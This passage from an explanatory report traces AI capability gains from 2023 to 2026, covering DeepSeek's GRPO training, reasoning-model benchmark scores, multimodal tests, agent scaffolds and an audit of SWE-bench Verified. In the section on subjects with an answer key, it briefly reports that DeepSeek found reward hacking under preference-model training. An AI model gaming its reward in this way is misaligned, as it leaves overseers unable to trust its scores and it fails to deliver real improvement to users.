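where E is the average over questions and their sampled answers. The ratio ρᵢ is the probability that the model now gives to answer oᵢ, divided by the probability it gave when it wrote that answer. Raising ρᵢ increases J when Aᵢ is positive and reduces it when Aᵢ is negative, so above-average answers become more probable. The clip removes the benefit of raising the probability of a good answer beyond 1 + ε times its old value, which keeps a single lucky group from changing the model too much. Dᵢ is a penalty for drifting away from a reference version of the model. If k is the reference version's probability for the answer divided by the current model's, then Dᵢ = k − ln k − 1, which is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise. DeepSeek set the weight β at only 0.001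 and replaced the reference with the latest model every 400 steps.

The main advantage of this method, called Group Relative Policy Optimization, is that it uses fewer computing resources. An older method, PPO, usually needs a second network, about as large as the model being trained, to predict how much reward an answer will receive. DeepSeek uses the group's average reward instead.

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, each using 32 questions with 16 answers per question, for a total of about 5.3 million answers. It tracked progress on AIME 2024, a contest for strong American secondary-school students in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. R1-Zero's average score on a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its score reached 86.7% when the researchers took the most common of 16 answers. Its responses grew longer on average throughout training, although no rule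 rewarded length. Both length and accuracy jumped at step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum response length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens.

R1-Zero was awkward to use because it switched between English and Chinese and its reasoning was hard to read. For the released model, R1, DeepSeek started with training on several thousand examples of readable reasoning, followed by more reinforcement learning and further training on general tasks. An intermediate version trained on the examples did worse than R1-Zero on AIME 2024, scoring 59.0%, but the next round of reinforcement learning raised the score to 74.0%. The final R1 scored 79.8%, barely more than R1-Zero.

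It is less clear how much of this ability was new. *DeepSeek-R1* concludes that the pre-trained model already had considerable potential for reasoning. The model's pre-training data also included many web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models, which DeepSeek says it did not add deliberately. R1-Zero may therefore have started with some of the habits it appeared to develop. The experiment shows that rewards for correct answers can make a model use such habits far more reliably, but it cannot show that reinforcement learning would produce them in a model that had none.

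### Paying for accuracy one question at a time

More computation also helps after training. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that o1's accuracy on AIME rose smoothly with more reinforcement learning and with more time spent on each problem. The charts plot computation on a logarithmic scale, so each step along the axis multiplies the amount of computation.

With one attempt per problem, o1 solved 74% of the AIME 2024 problems. Taking the most common answer from 64 attempts raised this to 83%, and using a separate scoring program to choose among 1,000 attempts raised it to 93%. GPT-4o gained much less from a majority vote over 64 attempts, rising from 9.3% to 13.4%. Voting works when wrong answers vary and the correct one recurs, which requires a model that is already fairly good at the problem.

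The 83% and 13% in OpenAI's launch announcement were majority votes over 64 attempts. The o1-preview model available that day scored 56.7% by majority vote and 44.6% on a single attempt. The single-attempt score was nearly five times GPT-4o's, but well below the announced 83%.

A model's score in a programming contest can depend heavily on how many submissions it is allowed. At the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a version of o1 with extra training in programming scored 213 points, in the 49th percentile, under the contest's limit of 50 submissions per problem. With 10,000 submissions per problem, it scored 362, above the threshold for a gold medal.

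### Scores by generation

Independent tests avoid some of these problems because one organisation runs every model. Epoch AI ran the test itself for the GPQA Diamond scores below. MATH Level 5 consists of the 1,324 hardest test problems in a collection drawn from decades of American competitions, according to Epoch AI's *MATH Level 5*. The last column gives results on the first version of ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. Most of the MATH Level 5 and ARC-AGI figures come from Epoch AI's *o1* and *GPT-4o (Nov 2024)*, and the 2025 ARC-AGI scores come from its profile of GPT-5.

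| Model | Version tested | Reasoning model | GPQA Diamond | MATH Level 5 | ARC-AGI-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | June 2023 | No | 31% | – | – |
| GPT-4 Turbo | April 2024 | No | 47% | – | – |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | September 2024 | No | 57% | 70% | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | October 2024 | No | 55% | 57% | – |
| GPT-4o | November 2024 | No | 48% | 50% | 5% |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | No | 69% | – | – |
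| o1-mini | September 2024 | Yes | 60–62% | 89% | 14% |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | Yes | 50% | 82% | 18% |
| o1 | December 2024 | Yes | 76–77% | 95% | 31% |
| o3 | April 2025 | Yes | 82% | – | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 2025 | Yes | 85% | – | 41% |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | Yes | 87% | – | 67% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Yes | 85% | – | 66% |

The scores of OpenAI's earlier models had nearly stopped rising when o1 appeared. Their best GPQA Diamond score rose by 18 points from June 2023 to May 2024, and then three successive versions of GPT-4o all scored 48% or 49%. The full o1, released less than a month after the last of these, scored 28 points higher. On MATH Level 5 it scored 45 points higher and made a tenth as many errors. On a broader measure, its composite index, Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 for models without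 reasoning.

Epoch AI's score of 50% for o1-preview on GPQA Diamond is probably too low. OpenAI reported 73.3%. The two organizations' figures for GPT-4o and o1 are within about two points of each other, so a general difference in method probably does not explain the gap. It would also be odd for o1-preview to score lower than the smaller o1-mini. The apparent tie between o1-preview and GPT-4o may therefore come from a faulty test run or an unsuitable setting. Epoch AI's records show a similar oddity for Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 84% for the March 2025 version, 67% for May and 85% for June.

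Small differences near the top of the table mean little. GPQA Diamond has only 198 questions, so the choice of questions alone gives a score of 85% a margin of error of about 5 points either way. GPT-5 clearly outscores GPT-4o, but the scores of GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are too close to rank the three models.

### A larger model against a longer answer

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, using the older approach of building a larger model without o1's kind of training. It scored 69% on GPQA Diamond, 21 points above the last GPT-4o, so increasing scale evidently still improved results. But o1 had scored 7 or 8 points higher than GPT-4.5 two months earlier, and its lead was wider in programming, at 61.7% against 44.9% on the Aider Polyglot test.

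The two models also differ in their data and other training, so the comparison is not a controlled experiment. Comparing DeepSeek's V3 and R1 comes closer to one, because they share a pre-trained base. In Epoch AI's tests on GPQA Diamond, the December 2024 version of V3 scored 57% and R1, released the next month, scored 72%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in which reasoning is optional, has three results of 66%, 77% and 80%, presumably for different amounts of thinking. Both cases suggest that reasoning adds roughly 10 to 15 percentage points to the score of a model of a given size on this test.

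Models that answer directly then matched part of that gain. An update to V3 in March 2025 reached 68%, and GPT-4.1 reached 67% in April. Developers can pass on what a reasoning model has learned by training another model on its answers. DeepSeek did this openly with several smaller models, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on R1's output scored 56%, compared with 47% for Meta's own latest model of that size. The two kinds of model were therefore less distinct by 2025 than when o1 appeared.

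### AIME and harder mathematics

Models improved so quickly on AIME-type problems that the tests became almost useless for comparing the best ones. Epoch AI's *OTIS Mock AIME 2024-2025* describes one such test, with 45 problems written by students on an olympiad training programme. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 both scored 84% on it, and GPT-5 scored 91%. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities* combines this test with the official 2025 AIME and the 2025 Harvard-MIT tournament. Grok 4 scored 88% on the combined set, compared with 85% for the best earlier models. A year before, models could solve only the easiest problems.

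By the end of 2025, the best models had almost no room left to improve on the AIME, a mathematics competition. Artificial Analysis' *AIME 2025 Benchmark* gives GPT-5.2 a score of 99.0% on that year's 30 problems. Scores were much lower on FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems, where Epoch AI measured 0% for GPT-4o, 9% for o1 and 25% for GPT-5.

### Why the two GPT jumps share almost no test

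When GPT-5 appeared, several newspapers and magazines reported that AI progress was slowing. *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt*, an article in the newsletter Obsolete, examined the evidence for one version of this claim. Alex Wilkins of New Scientist had written that on many benchmarks GPT-5 improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. When asked for examples, he cited MMLU, where GPT-3 scored 44%, GPT-4 scored 86% and GPT-5 only a few points more, and HumanEval, where the three models scored 0%, 67% and 93.4%.

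The figures are accurate, but they don't show that progress slowed. GPT-4 scored 86% on MMLU, so later models could gain at most 14 points and could not repeat the earlier 42-point jump. Progress on HumanEval sped up when measured by the share of errors removed. GPT-4 eliminated 67% of GPT-3's errors, and GPT-5 eliminated 80% of GPT-4's.

GPQA Diamond has the reverse problem. GPT-4 scored so close to chance that the test is almost useless for measuring earlier models. Epoch AI measured 27% to 28% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 31% for GPT-4. GPT-5 then gained 54 points over GPT-4. Judged by this test alone, GPT-4 would seem to be hardly an advance. A benchmark can measure a jump only while the older model has room to improve and the newer one scores above chance.

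That is why Epoch AI used different tests for the two jumps, with a method it describes as naive. It took scores from its own database, launch announcements and public leaderboards, but could not get results for the original March 2023 version of GPT-4 on three of the later tests. It used the June 2023 update for GPQA Diamond and MATH Level 5, and GPT-4 Turbo from April 2024, a considerably better model, for the mock AIME. The gains it calculated are therefore lower bounds, especially in competition mathematics.

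OpenAI has proposed prediction error as a single scale for comparing all the GPT models. On the company's internal code, GPT-3.5 had an average error, or log-perplexity, of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability assigned to the correct next token rose from 37% to 40%. The change looks small, but GPT-3.5 was a fluent chatbot, while GPT-4 could also use chains of thought. But reasoning does not lower prediction error, as OpenAI acknowledges, so the scale leaves out much of what changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

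### ARC-AGI, the puzzles that held out longer

ARC-AGI tests whether a model can work out an unfamiliar rule. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, where the same rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and then gives a new grid to transform. The puzzles need little knowledge, and people generally find them much easier than AIME problems.

The early reasoning model o1 scored modestly on the ARC-AGI puzzles compared with its results on mathematics and programming exams. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, used the same procedure as it had for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The December 2024 version of o1 solved 31% of the puzzles. That month, a preview of o3 reached 75.7%, or 87.5% with about 172 times as much computation. The versions that OpenAI later sold scored lower. According to Epoch AI, o3-pro, which uses more computation per question than the standard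 o3, scored 59% in June 2025, while GPT-5 scored 66%.

The second version of the test, ARC-AGI-2, has puzzles that combine several rules or apply a rule differently depending on context. GPT-4o scored 0% on it, and o3 scored about 3% in May 2025. That summer, Grok 4 reached 16% and GPT-5 reached 10%. A critic could reasonably have argued at the time that reasoning models had mastered exam questions without becoming much better at unfamiliar problems.

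By November 2026, the best scores in Epoch AI's records were 99% on the first version of ARC-AGI and 96% on the second. The second version had gone from almost unsolved to almost saturated in 18 months. This is strong evidence against the view that training on checkable answers cannot help with new kinds of puzzle, but it does not rule out that developers prepared for this type of puzzle specifically. Every ARC-AGI puzzle has exactly one correct grid, so a developer can generate thousands of similar puzzles and use them for reinforcement learning.

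### Had the models seen the questions?

Contamination, the presence of test questions in the training data, is a serious concern with competition mathematics. The MATH problems had been public for years. The AIME 2024 problems and answers were easy to find online before most reasoning models came out, and some models show strong signs of having trained on them. Small differences between models on that exam are therefore unreliable.

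The rise in R1-Zero's score is harder to explain in this way. Its base model could have memorised AIME 2024 questions during pre-training, but it scored only 15.6% before reinforcement learning began. Leaked questions in the later training could account for some of the 62-point gain, though DeepSeek would have had to include a large share of the exam.

New competitions give a cleaner test if the exam took place after the model's training. AIME 2025 does not meet that condition for GPT-5.2, because the exam took place in February 2025 and the model's knowledge cutoff is August 2025. GPT-5's cutoff is September 2024, before the exam, and its coding version, GPT-5 Codex, scored 98.7% in Artificial Analysis's tests, almost the same as GPT-5.2. A cutoff date mainly describes the pre-training data, so post-training could still have included newer problems. Even so, the similar scores make it unlikely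 that memorisation explains most of GPT-5.2's score.

### Subjects with an answer key

A different objection is that reasoning models improved mainly in subjects where a program can check the answer, and that benchmarks exaggerate the overall gain because they come from the same subjects. The evidence from the first generation largely supports this. GPQA Diamond covers three sciences, and OpenAI reported the scores for each, on a single attempt:

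| Subject | GPT-4o | o1 | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 59.5% | 92.8% | 33.3 |
| Chemistry | 40.2% | 64.7% | 24.5 |
| Biology | 61.6% | 69.2% | 7.6 |

Physics questions often require a long calculation, whereas biology questions depend more on knowledge, which extra reasoning steps cannot supply. OpenAI also asked people to compare answers from o1-preview and GPT-4o without telling them which model wrote which. They strongly preferred o1-preview for mathematics, programming and data analysis, but not for some writing tasks.

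DeepSeek's intermediate versions show the same pattern within a single model. The round of reinforcement learning that raised the AIME score from 59.0% to 74.0% added under 6 points on AlpacaEval, which gives the model everyday requests and measures how often a judge prefers its answers. On ArenaHard, a similar test, the score fell by nearly 4 points. Both scores rose sharply only in the last stage, when DeepSeek added rewards from a model trained to predict which answers people would prefer.

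*DeepSeek-R1* reports that longer training against a preference model leads to reward hacking, in which the model being trained scores well without giving better answers. DeepSeek therefore used preference-model rewards, which have this problem where an answer key does not, only in the final 400 of 1,700 steps. Software engineering attempts took so long to evaluate that DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on them. As a result, R1 showed no great improvement over V3 in that field.

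SimpleBench, a set of common-sense questions that are easy for people, also separates the two kinds of ability. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had no reasoning training, scored 41%, about the same as o1's 40%. The small reasoning model o3-mini scored 23%, despite reaching 77% on GPQA Diamond. Later models did better, with Epoch AI listing 57% for GPT-5 and 62% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The gains thus extended beyond mathematics, though they came first and were largest there.

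### Right answers and sound proofs

AIME problems require only a numerical answer. A model can reach the right one by spotting a pattern in small cases and assuming that it continues, which would earn few marks as a proof. For *Proof or Bluff?* (March 2025), Petrov and colleagues had experts grade models' complete solutions to the six problems of that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad. DeepSeek-R1 and the other models in the first round all scored below 5%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which the researchers added soon afterwards, scored about 25%. R1 had scored nearly 80% on AIME 2024, which was a poor guide to its ability to write proofs.

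In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced a gold-medal score of 35 out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which also requires full proofs. The contest's graders marked Google's solutions, while OpenAI used former medallists it had recruited. Both companies used unreleased models, so the difference between the March and July results overstates how much publicly available models improved in those four months.

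Epoch AI has rated competition problems on a common difficulty scale, on which AIME problems range from 2 to 6. Public models solve more than 95% of problems rated 5 or lower, and GPT-5 solves more than 67% of those rated 6 or 7. Epoch AI attributes the remaining gap at that level to reliability.

By 2026, OpenAI was giving its models unsolved problems. OpenAI says the results became groundbreaking once it moved to a model with a log-perplexity of about 0.76, and it attributes such new abilities to better pre-training. If that is right, the larger models that seemed to lose out to reasoning models in early 2025 became important again as a base for further reasoning training.

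## Handling of images, sound and video

The science and mathematics scores so far come almost entirely from written questions. Between 2023 and 2025, frontier models also began to accept photographs, speech and video, and some began to produce pictures and speech. Developers had announced nearly all of these kinds of input and output by the end of 2024. Performance varied widely. The best models caught up with university students on exam questions about diagrams but scored below six-year-olds on simple visual puzzles.

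### What each family could take in and produce

OpenAI announced GPT-4 with image input in March 2023, but at first made that feature available only to Be My Eyes, an app that helps blind people. ChatGPT users got it about six months later. Google trained Gemini 1.0 on text, images, sound and video together, but its chatbot Bard at first used the model only for text prompts.

Gemini 1.5 Pro could process about an hour of video, mainly because of its million-token context window. Google's software samples one frame a second and counts 258 tokens for the frame and 32 for the sound, so an hour of video uses about 1.04 million tokens (3,600 × 290).

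The gap between announcement and availability was widest for GPT-4o. OpenAI said in May 2024 that it could take any mix of text, sound, images and video as input and produce any mix of text, sound and images. At launch, customers got text and image input with text output, which GPT-4 Turbo already offered. The table gives dates from OpenAI's and Google's announcements.

| Ability | Announced | Available to many users |
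|---|---|---|
| GPT-4: image input | March 2023 | From late September 2023, paying ChatGPT users |
| GPT-4o: speech in and out through one network | May 2024 | September 2024, paying ChatGPT users |
| GPT-4o: live video in conversation | May 2024 | December 2024, paying ChatGPT users |
| GPT-4o: image output | May 2024 | March 2025, ChatGPT |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash: image output | December 2024 | March 2025, developers, as an experiment |

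Later model families added few new modalities. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro both take in text, images, sound and video and return text, while Google offers separate models, such as Gemini 3 Pro Image, for generating images. Developers could also compete without supporting every modality. Anthropic's Claude models accepted images from March 2024 but still did not accept sound or video at the end of 2025.

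### One network or a chain of models

A product can handle speech even if its language model cannot. The first voice mode in ChatGPT chained three models. A speech recogniser turned the user's words into text, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 wrote a reply, and a synthesiser read the reply aloud. The language model received and produced only text, so it could not detect tone, background noise or a second speaker, or produce laughter or singing.

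In a single-network design, an encoder turns short slices of sound into lists of numbers that the network processes alongside text tokens. The network can then predict sound as well as words. Training adjusts the whole network to produce good spoken replies, so the network can learn to answer differently when a speaker sounds hesitant. GPT-4o follows this design, although OpenAI has not published the details.

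The delays that OpenAI published allow a rough comparison. The chain took 2.8 seconds on average with GPT-3.5 and 5.4 seconds with GPT-4. Let r be the time for recognition, s the time for synthesis and m the time for the language model. If r and s were the same in both cases, then

r + m(GPT-3.5) + s = 2.8 and r + m(GPT-4) + s = 5.4.

The chain took 2.6 seconds longer with GPT-4 than with GPT-3.5. The GPT-4 step therefore took at least 2.6 seconds, and speech recognition and synthesis together took at most 2.8 seconds. GPT-4o responded in 0.32 seconds on average, about 17 times faster than the GPT-4 chain and close to the usual gap between speakers in human conversation.

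Removing the recogniser and synthesiser can account for at most 2.8 of the 5.1 seconds saved, so at least 2.3 seconds must have come from a faster step in the middle. GPT-4o was also twice as fast as GPT-4 Turbo for text, and a single network can start speaking before it has composed the whole reply. The seventeenfold improvement therefore fairly measures the change in the product, but overstates how much of it came from using a single network.

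Image generation changed in a similar way. ChatGPT originally wrote a description and passed it to a separate model, DALL·E 3, which received nothing else from the conversation. In March 2025, GPT-4o began generating images itself.

### Voice from 2024 to 2026

After GPT-4o, OpenAI's voice mode fell far behind its text models. Willison (2026) notes that it still ran on a GPT-4o-era model when OpenAI replaced it in July 2026. According to *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, the old voice mode scored 45.3% on the science questions of GPQA in OpenAI's own tests, and 0.7% on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web. The GPQA score is only a few points below GPT-4o's written scores on GPQA Diamond in 2024, although the two sets of questions may differ.

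Its replacement, GPT-Live, scored 84.2% and 75.2% on the same two tests. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) attributes the change to splitting the work between two models. A voice model listens and speaks at the same time, deciding many times a second whether to talk, wait or interrupt, and passes harder questions to GPT-5.5. The previous version waited for silence before answering, so it could mistake a pause for the end of a question.

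OpenAI had thus gone back to joining models, but the voice model still receives the audio directly, which avoids the old chain's bottleneck. Most of the gain on GPQA presumably comes from GPT-5.5 rather than from better audio processing. People preferred conversations with GPT-Live to those with its predecessor 75.7% of the time, which is better evidence about the voice model itself. OpenAI published no comparison with rival voice models and no response times to compare with the 2024 figures. The new version launched without live video or screen sharing, so anyone who wanted those features had to return to an older mode.

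### College exams with pictures

*MMMU* (Yue, Ni and colleagues, 2023) is the most widely used test of image understanding from this period. It contains 11,550 questions from college exams, quizzes and textbooks in 30 subjects, with images such as circuit diagrams, X-rays and sheet music. The human baseline comes from 90 final-year students, three for each subject, who could consult textbooks but not the internet.

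Many of the questions turned out to be answerable without the picture. One asks for the five stages of a viral infection in order, and a model that knows the biology can simply choose the option with the right sequence. Yue, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *MMMU-Pro*, made a harder version in three steps:

1. They gave the questions to four text-only models, ten times each, and removed any question that at least three of the models usually got right.
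2. They raised the number of options from four to as many as ten.
3. They made a second copy of each question as a screenshot or photograph, so that the model has to read the question from the image.

The MMMU-Pro score is the average over the two formats. GPT-4o scored 17 points lower than on the original test. The human figures for MMMU-Pro are estimates based on students' answers to the original test, because nobody took the new version.

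The scores for o1 and GPT-5 come from OpenAI's announcements of those models, and the score for Gemini 3 Pro comes from Google's announcement of that model. The rest come from Yue and colleagues, who ran some of the tests themselves and took the other scores from developers.

| Model or group | Released | MMMU | MMMU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | – | 22% | 13% |
| GPT-4 with image input | September 2023 | 56.8% | – |
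| Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | 59.4% | – |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 69.1% | 51.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 68.3% | 51.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | August 2024 version | 65.8% | 46.9% |
| o1 | December 2024 | 78.2% | – |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 84.2% | – |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | – | 81.0% |
| Students: lowest, middle, highest | – | 76.2%, 82.6%, 88.6% | 73.0%, 80.8%, 85.4% (estimated) |

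By late 2025 the best models had reached the middle student result on both versions. On Video-MMMU, a set of questions about recorded lectures, Google reported 83.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 87.6% for Gemini 3 Pro.

### Better reasoning or better sight

GPT-5 scored 27 points higher on MMMU than GPT-4. That gain cannot be divided exactly between reasoning and perception, but GPT-4's errors allow a rough estimate. Yue and colleagues had experts examine 150 of GPT-4's wrong answers. The experts traced 35% to misreading the image, 29% to missing knowledge and 26% to faulty reasoning. GPT-4 got about 43% of the questions wrong, so it lost roughly 15 points to misread images, 13 to missing knowledge and 11 to faulty reasoning. Improvement in only one of these areas could not have produced the full 27-point gain.

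The order in which the models were released supports the same conclusion. The first 12 points came between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, before OpenAI released a reasoning model, so better perception and knowledge probably account for most of them. The next 9 came with o1 and are probably mostly due to reasoning. The last 6, from o1 to GPT-5, could come from either. On this estimate, reasoning contributed between a third and a little over half of the total.

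Reasoning can add that much without any change in how well a model perceives images. When Yue and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to work step by step on the ten-option questions, its score rose from 42.7% to 55.0%. The same instruction raised GPT-4o's score by 14 points in engineering but by under 2 in art and design, where there is less to calculate. Reading the text in the screenshots was not the main obstacle, since GPT-4o transcribed it with 92% accuracy and telling it to transcribe the question first barely changed its score.

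### Tests of simple seeing

Exam questions test sight and knowledge together, so a model can make up for weakness in one with strength in the other. In *Vision language models are blind*, Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues (2024) tried to test sight alone with seven tasks, including counting how many times two lines cross, deciding whether two circles overlap, and following coloured paths on a small subway map. GPT-4o scored 50%, Gemini 1.5 Pro 58% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 78%, compared with 24% for guessing. The researchers expected people to score 100% but did not test this.

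Most models did much better when the shapes were further apart. To find where the information was lost, the researchers examined two small open models, in which an encoder converts the image into numbers and a language model then interprets them. A simple classifier given the encoder's numbers solved the circle and line tasks with over 99% accuracy. So at least in those two models, the encoder's output contained the answer, but the language model failed to extract it. Models that reason at length before answering scored about 72%, slightly below ordinary ones.

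Scores on this kind of test later improved, but not for every developer. The Visual Physics Comprehension Test (VPCT) shows a ball above a set of ramps and asks which of three buckets it will land in. In results that Epoch AI collected, GPT-4o scored 40% and o1 37%, little better than guessing, although o1 scored far higher than GPT-4o on MMMU. OpenAI's later models improved to 52% (o3) and 66% (GPT-5). Claude Opus 4.1, released two days before GPT-5, scored 33%.

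*BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) contains 388 questions that need almost no language or background knowledge, drawn from textbooks for children under 12 and from tests of visual development. Adults scored 94.1%. Gemini 3 Pro scored 49.7%, about 15 points ahead of the next model and some 20 points behind six-year-olds in a small pilot study. The gap between developers was again wide. On fine visual distinctions, such as matching an object to its shadow, Gemini scored 46%, GPT-5.2 27% and Claude Opus 4.5 14%. All the models ran at their highest reasoning setting if they had one.

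Tracing a line through a tangle remained especially hard for models. People matched the ends correctly 89.5% of the time, compared with 31.6% for GPT-5.2 and 13.2% for Gemini. A person can follow the line with a finger, but a model that reasons in words has to describe the line's shape, and there are few words for such shapes.

In another test, *MissingBench-Verified* (2026), researchers edited an essential part out of each picture and asked models whether it was visible. GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o gave each of the three possible answers at rates that differed by less than one percentage point. More reasoning effort did not help either. OpenAI's mathematics scores rose enormously in the 19 months between the two models, but performance on this task did not measurably improve.

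Results from mid-2026 are better but still uneven. For *Blind-Spots-Bench*, Santelmo, Wei and colleagues (2026) asked students for questions that people find easy but the leading models of October 2025 got wrong. Gemini 3.1 Pro then correctly answered 83% of the text questions and 67% of the questions with images, and GPT-5.5 correctly answered 84% and 59%. No model exceeded 60% at counting objects in a picture.

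Because the students chose questions that models had failed, the scores understate general ability. The gap between text and image scores is more informative, since the students chose both kinds of question in the same way. But only about 43 questions have image input, so the difference between the two models could easily be chance. Drawing was harder still. When asked for images such as a clock showing a particular time, Gemini 3 Pro Image succeeded on 55% of requests and OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 on 51%. These results predate GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4.

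### Features added once and skills that grow

Counting the modalities that models support does not meaningfully measure the pace of progress, because a model either accepts a modality such as sound or does not. By that count, progress would look rapid in 2023 and 2024 and almost absent in 2025, when OpenAI and Google were delivering much of what they had already announced.

The pace of progress within a modality depends heavily on the test. On MMMU, OpenAI's best score rose by about 15 points a year from September 2023 to August 2025, eliminating 63% of the original errors. Over much the same period, the models' ability to notice a missing part hardly changed. On spoken science questions, scores rose 39 points in a single release, after voice had spent nearly two years on a model of the same era. The average gain for voice, about 20 points a year, therefore does not reflect the progress users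 saw in any year.

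## Agent tasks timed against people

Most tests of images and speech require a single answer, but much paid work involves many steps that depend on one another. From 2023 to 2025, developers increasingly trained models to do such work as agents, which use tools like a code editor, a web browser or a whole computer. METR, which measures a task's length by how long it takes a person, estimates that the length of task the best model could complete half the time rose from about four minutes to about five hours over that period.

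### The loop of model, tool and result

A language model only produces tokens, so it cannot run a program or click a button by itself. The software around it, its scaffold, does this in a loop:

1. The scaffold sends the model the task and a description of each available tool.
2. The model writes a request to use a tool, such as a command that runs a program's tests.
3. The scaffold carries out the request and adds the result to the model's context.
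4. The model reads the result and makes its next request. The loop ends when the model declares the task finished or reaches a limit on time or tokens.

Developers added the necessary features over about two years.

| Date | Feature | What the model could do |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | Function calling, in OpenAI's service for developers | Request an action from other software in a fixed format |
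| July 2023 | Code Interpreter, for paying ChatGPT users | Write Python code, run it and use the output |
| October 2024 | Computer use, with the updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Read screenshots, move the cursor and type |
| December 2024 | Deep Research from Google, followed by OpenAI's in February 2025 | Search many web pages and write a report with sources |
| February 2025 | Claude Code from Anthropic, followed by OpenAI's Codex agent in May | Edit files and run tests across a software project |

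Function calling typically uses JSON, a strict text format in which one misplaced quotation mark can make a request unreadable. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) describes an option to send plain text instead, because such errors are more likely in requests containing hundreds of lines of code.

Small gains in reliability matter a great deal on long tasks. If an agent gets each step right 98% of the time and cannot recover from an error, its chance of completing 50 steps is 0.98^50, or 36%. At 99% per step, the chance is 61%, and the number of steps it can complete half the time roughly doubles, from 34 to 69.

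Real agents can also notice a mistake and try something else, and they became much better at this. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, examined 31 failed attempts by GPT-4 Turbo and 32 by o1. GPT-4 Turbo kept repeating an unsuccessful action in 12 cases, compared with 2 for o1. GPT-4 Turbo gave up too early in 8 cases and o1 in 16, though o1's failures were on harder tasks.

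### Software repairs on SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench is a set of real bug reports and feature requests from 12 open-source Python projects. The agent receives the report and the project's code from before the fix, and has to edit the files. Hidden tests then check whether the edit solves the problem without breaking anything else.

Some of the original problems were vague or had unfair tests, so OpenAI and the benchmark's creators made a cleaner version in August 2024. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), 93 software developers reviewed 1,699 problems, with three developers for each. OpenAI discarded any problem in which even one reviewer found a serious fault, which removed 68.3% of them, and chose 500 of the rest.

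The reviewers also estimated how long each fix would take an engineer already familiar with the code. They put 196 of the 500 fixes at under 15 minutes and only 45 at over an hour. Even a very high score is therefore weak evidence that an agent can do long tasks.

| Model | Release | Score | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 33.2% | Best of several open-source scaffolds |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 54.6% | OpenAI's test, 477 problems |
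| o3 | April 2025 | 69.1% | OpenAI's test, 477 problems |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 74.9% | OpenAI's test, 477 problems, with an added prompt |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 80.9% | Anthropic's test |

Part of this rise comes from better scaffolds. On SWE-bench Lite, an easier subset of the original benchmark, GPT-4 scored 2.7% with an early scaffold that retrieved relevant text and 28.3% with a later one called CodeR. Obsolete compares 2.8% for GPT-4 Turbo on SWE-bench Verified with 65% for GPT-5. The 2.8% is so close to GPT-4's 2.7% that it probably reflects a similarly simple scaffold, in which case the comparison exaggerates how much the models themselves improved. GPT-5's score also depends on the setup, since OpenAI reported one nearly 10 points higher.

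OpenAI left out 23 of the 500 problems because their solutions did not reliably pass the tests on its computers. GPT-5 therefore solved about 357 of 477. Its score on the full set would be between 71.5%, if it failed all 23, and 76.1%, if it solved them all. The omission hardly affects the comparison with o3, but it could reverse a narrow lead over another company's model.

GPT-5 also received a short prompt telling it to check its solutions thoroughly. OpenAI found that the prompt did not help o3, so giving it only to GPT-5 does not seem to have disadvantaged o3. GPT-5 needed 45% fewer tool calls than o3, an improvement the score does not reflect.

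### The audit of February 2026

The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months to February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 problems that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and the audit found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems.

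The most common fault, in 35.5% of the audited problems, was a test that accepts only one way of writing the solution. One test requires a function named `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentions. Another 18.8% had tests for things the description leaves out. One description covers a single bug in a mathematical function, but the tests also check the fixes for two others.

About 82 problems, or 16.4% of the benchmark, are faulty. If no agent could solve any of them without inside knowledge, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. GPT-5 scored 8.7 points below that ceiling, and the next six points gained closed more than two thirds of the gap. The slowdown in late 2025 is therefore roughly what one would expect near this ceiling, even if the models kept improving at the same pace.

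Contamination inflates the scores. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a parameter called `edit_only`, and the model's reasoning included information about it from the software's release notes. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the problems. All three reproduced details of some problems or their fixes, and Gemini did so for one problem when given only its identification number. GPT-5 had the solutions and could have revealed them in its questions, so another model checked the strongest cases for leaks.

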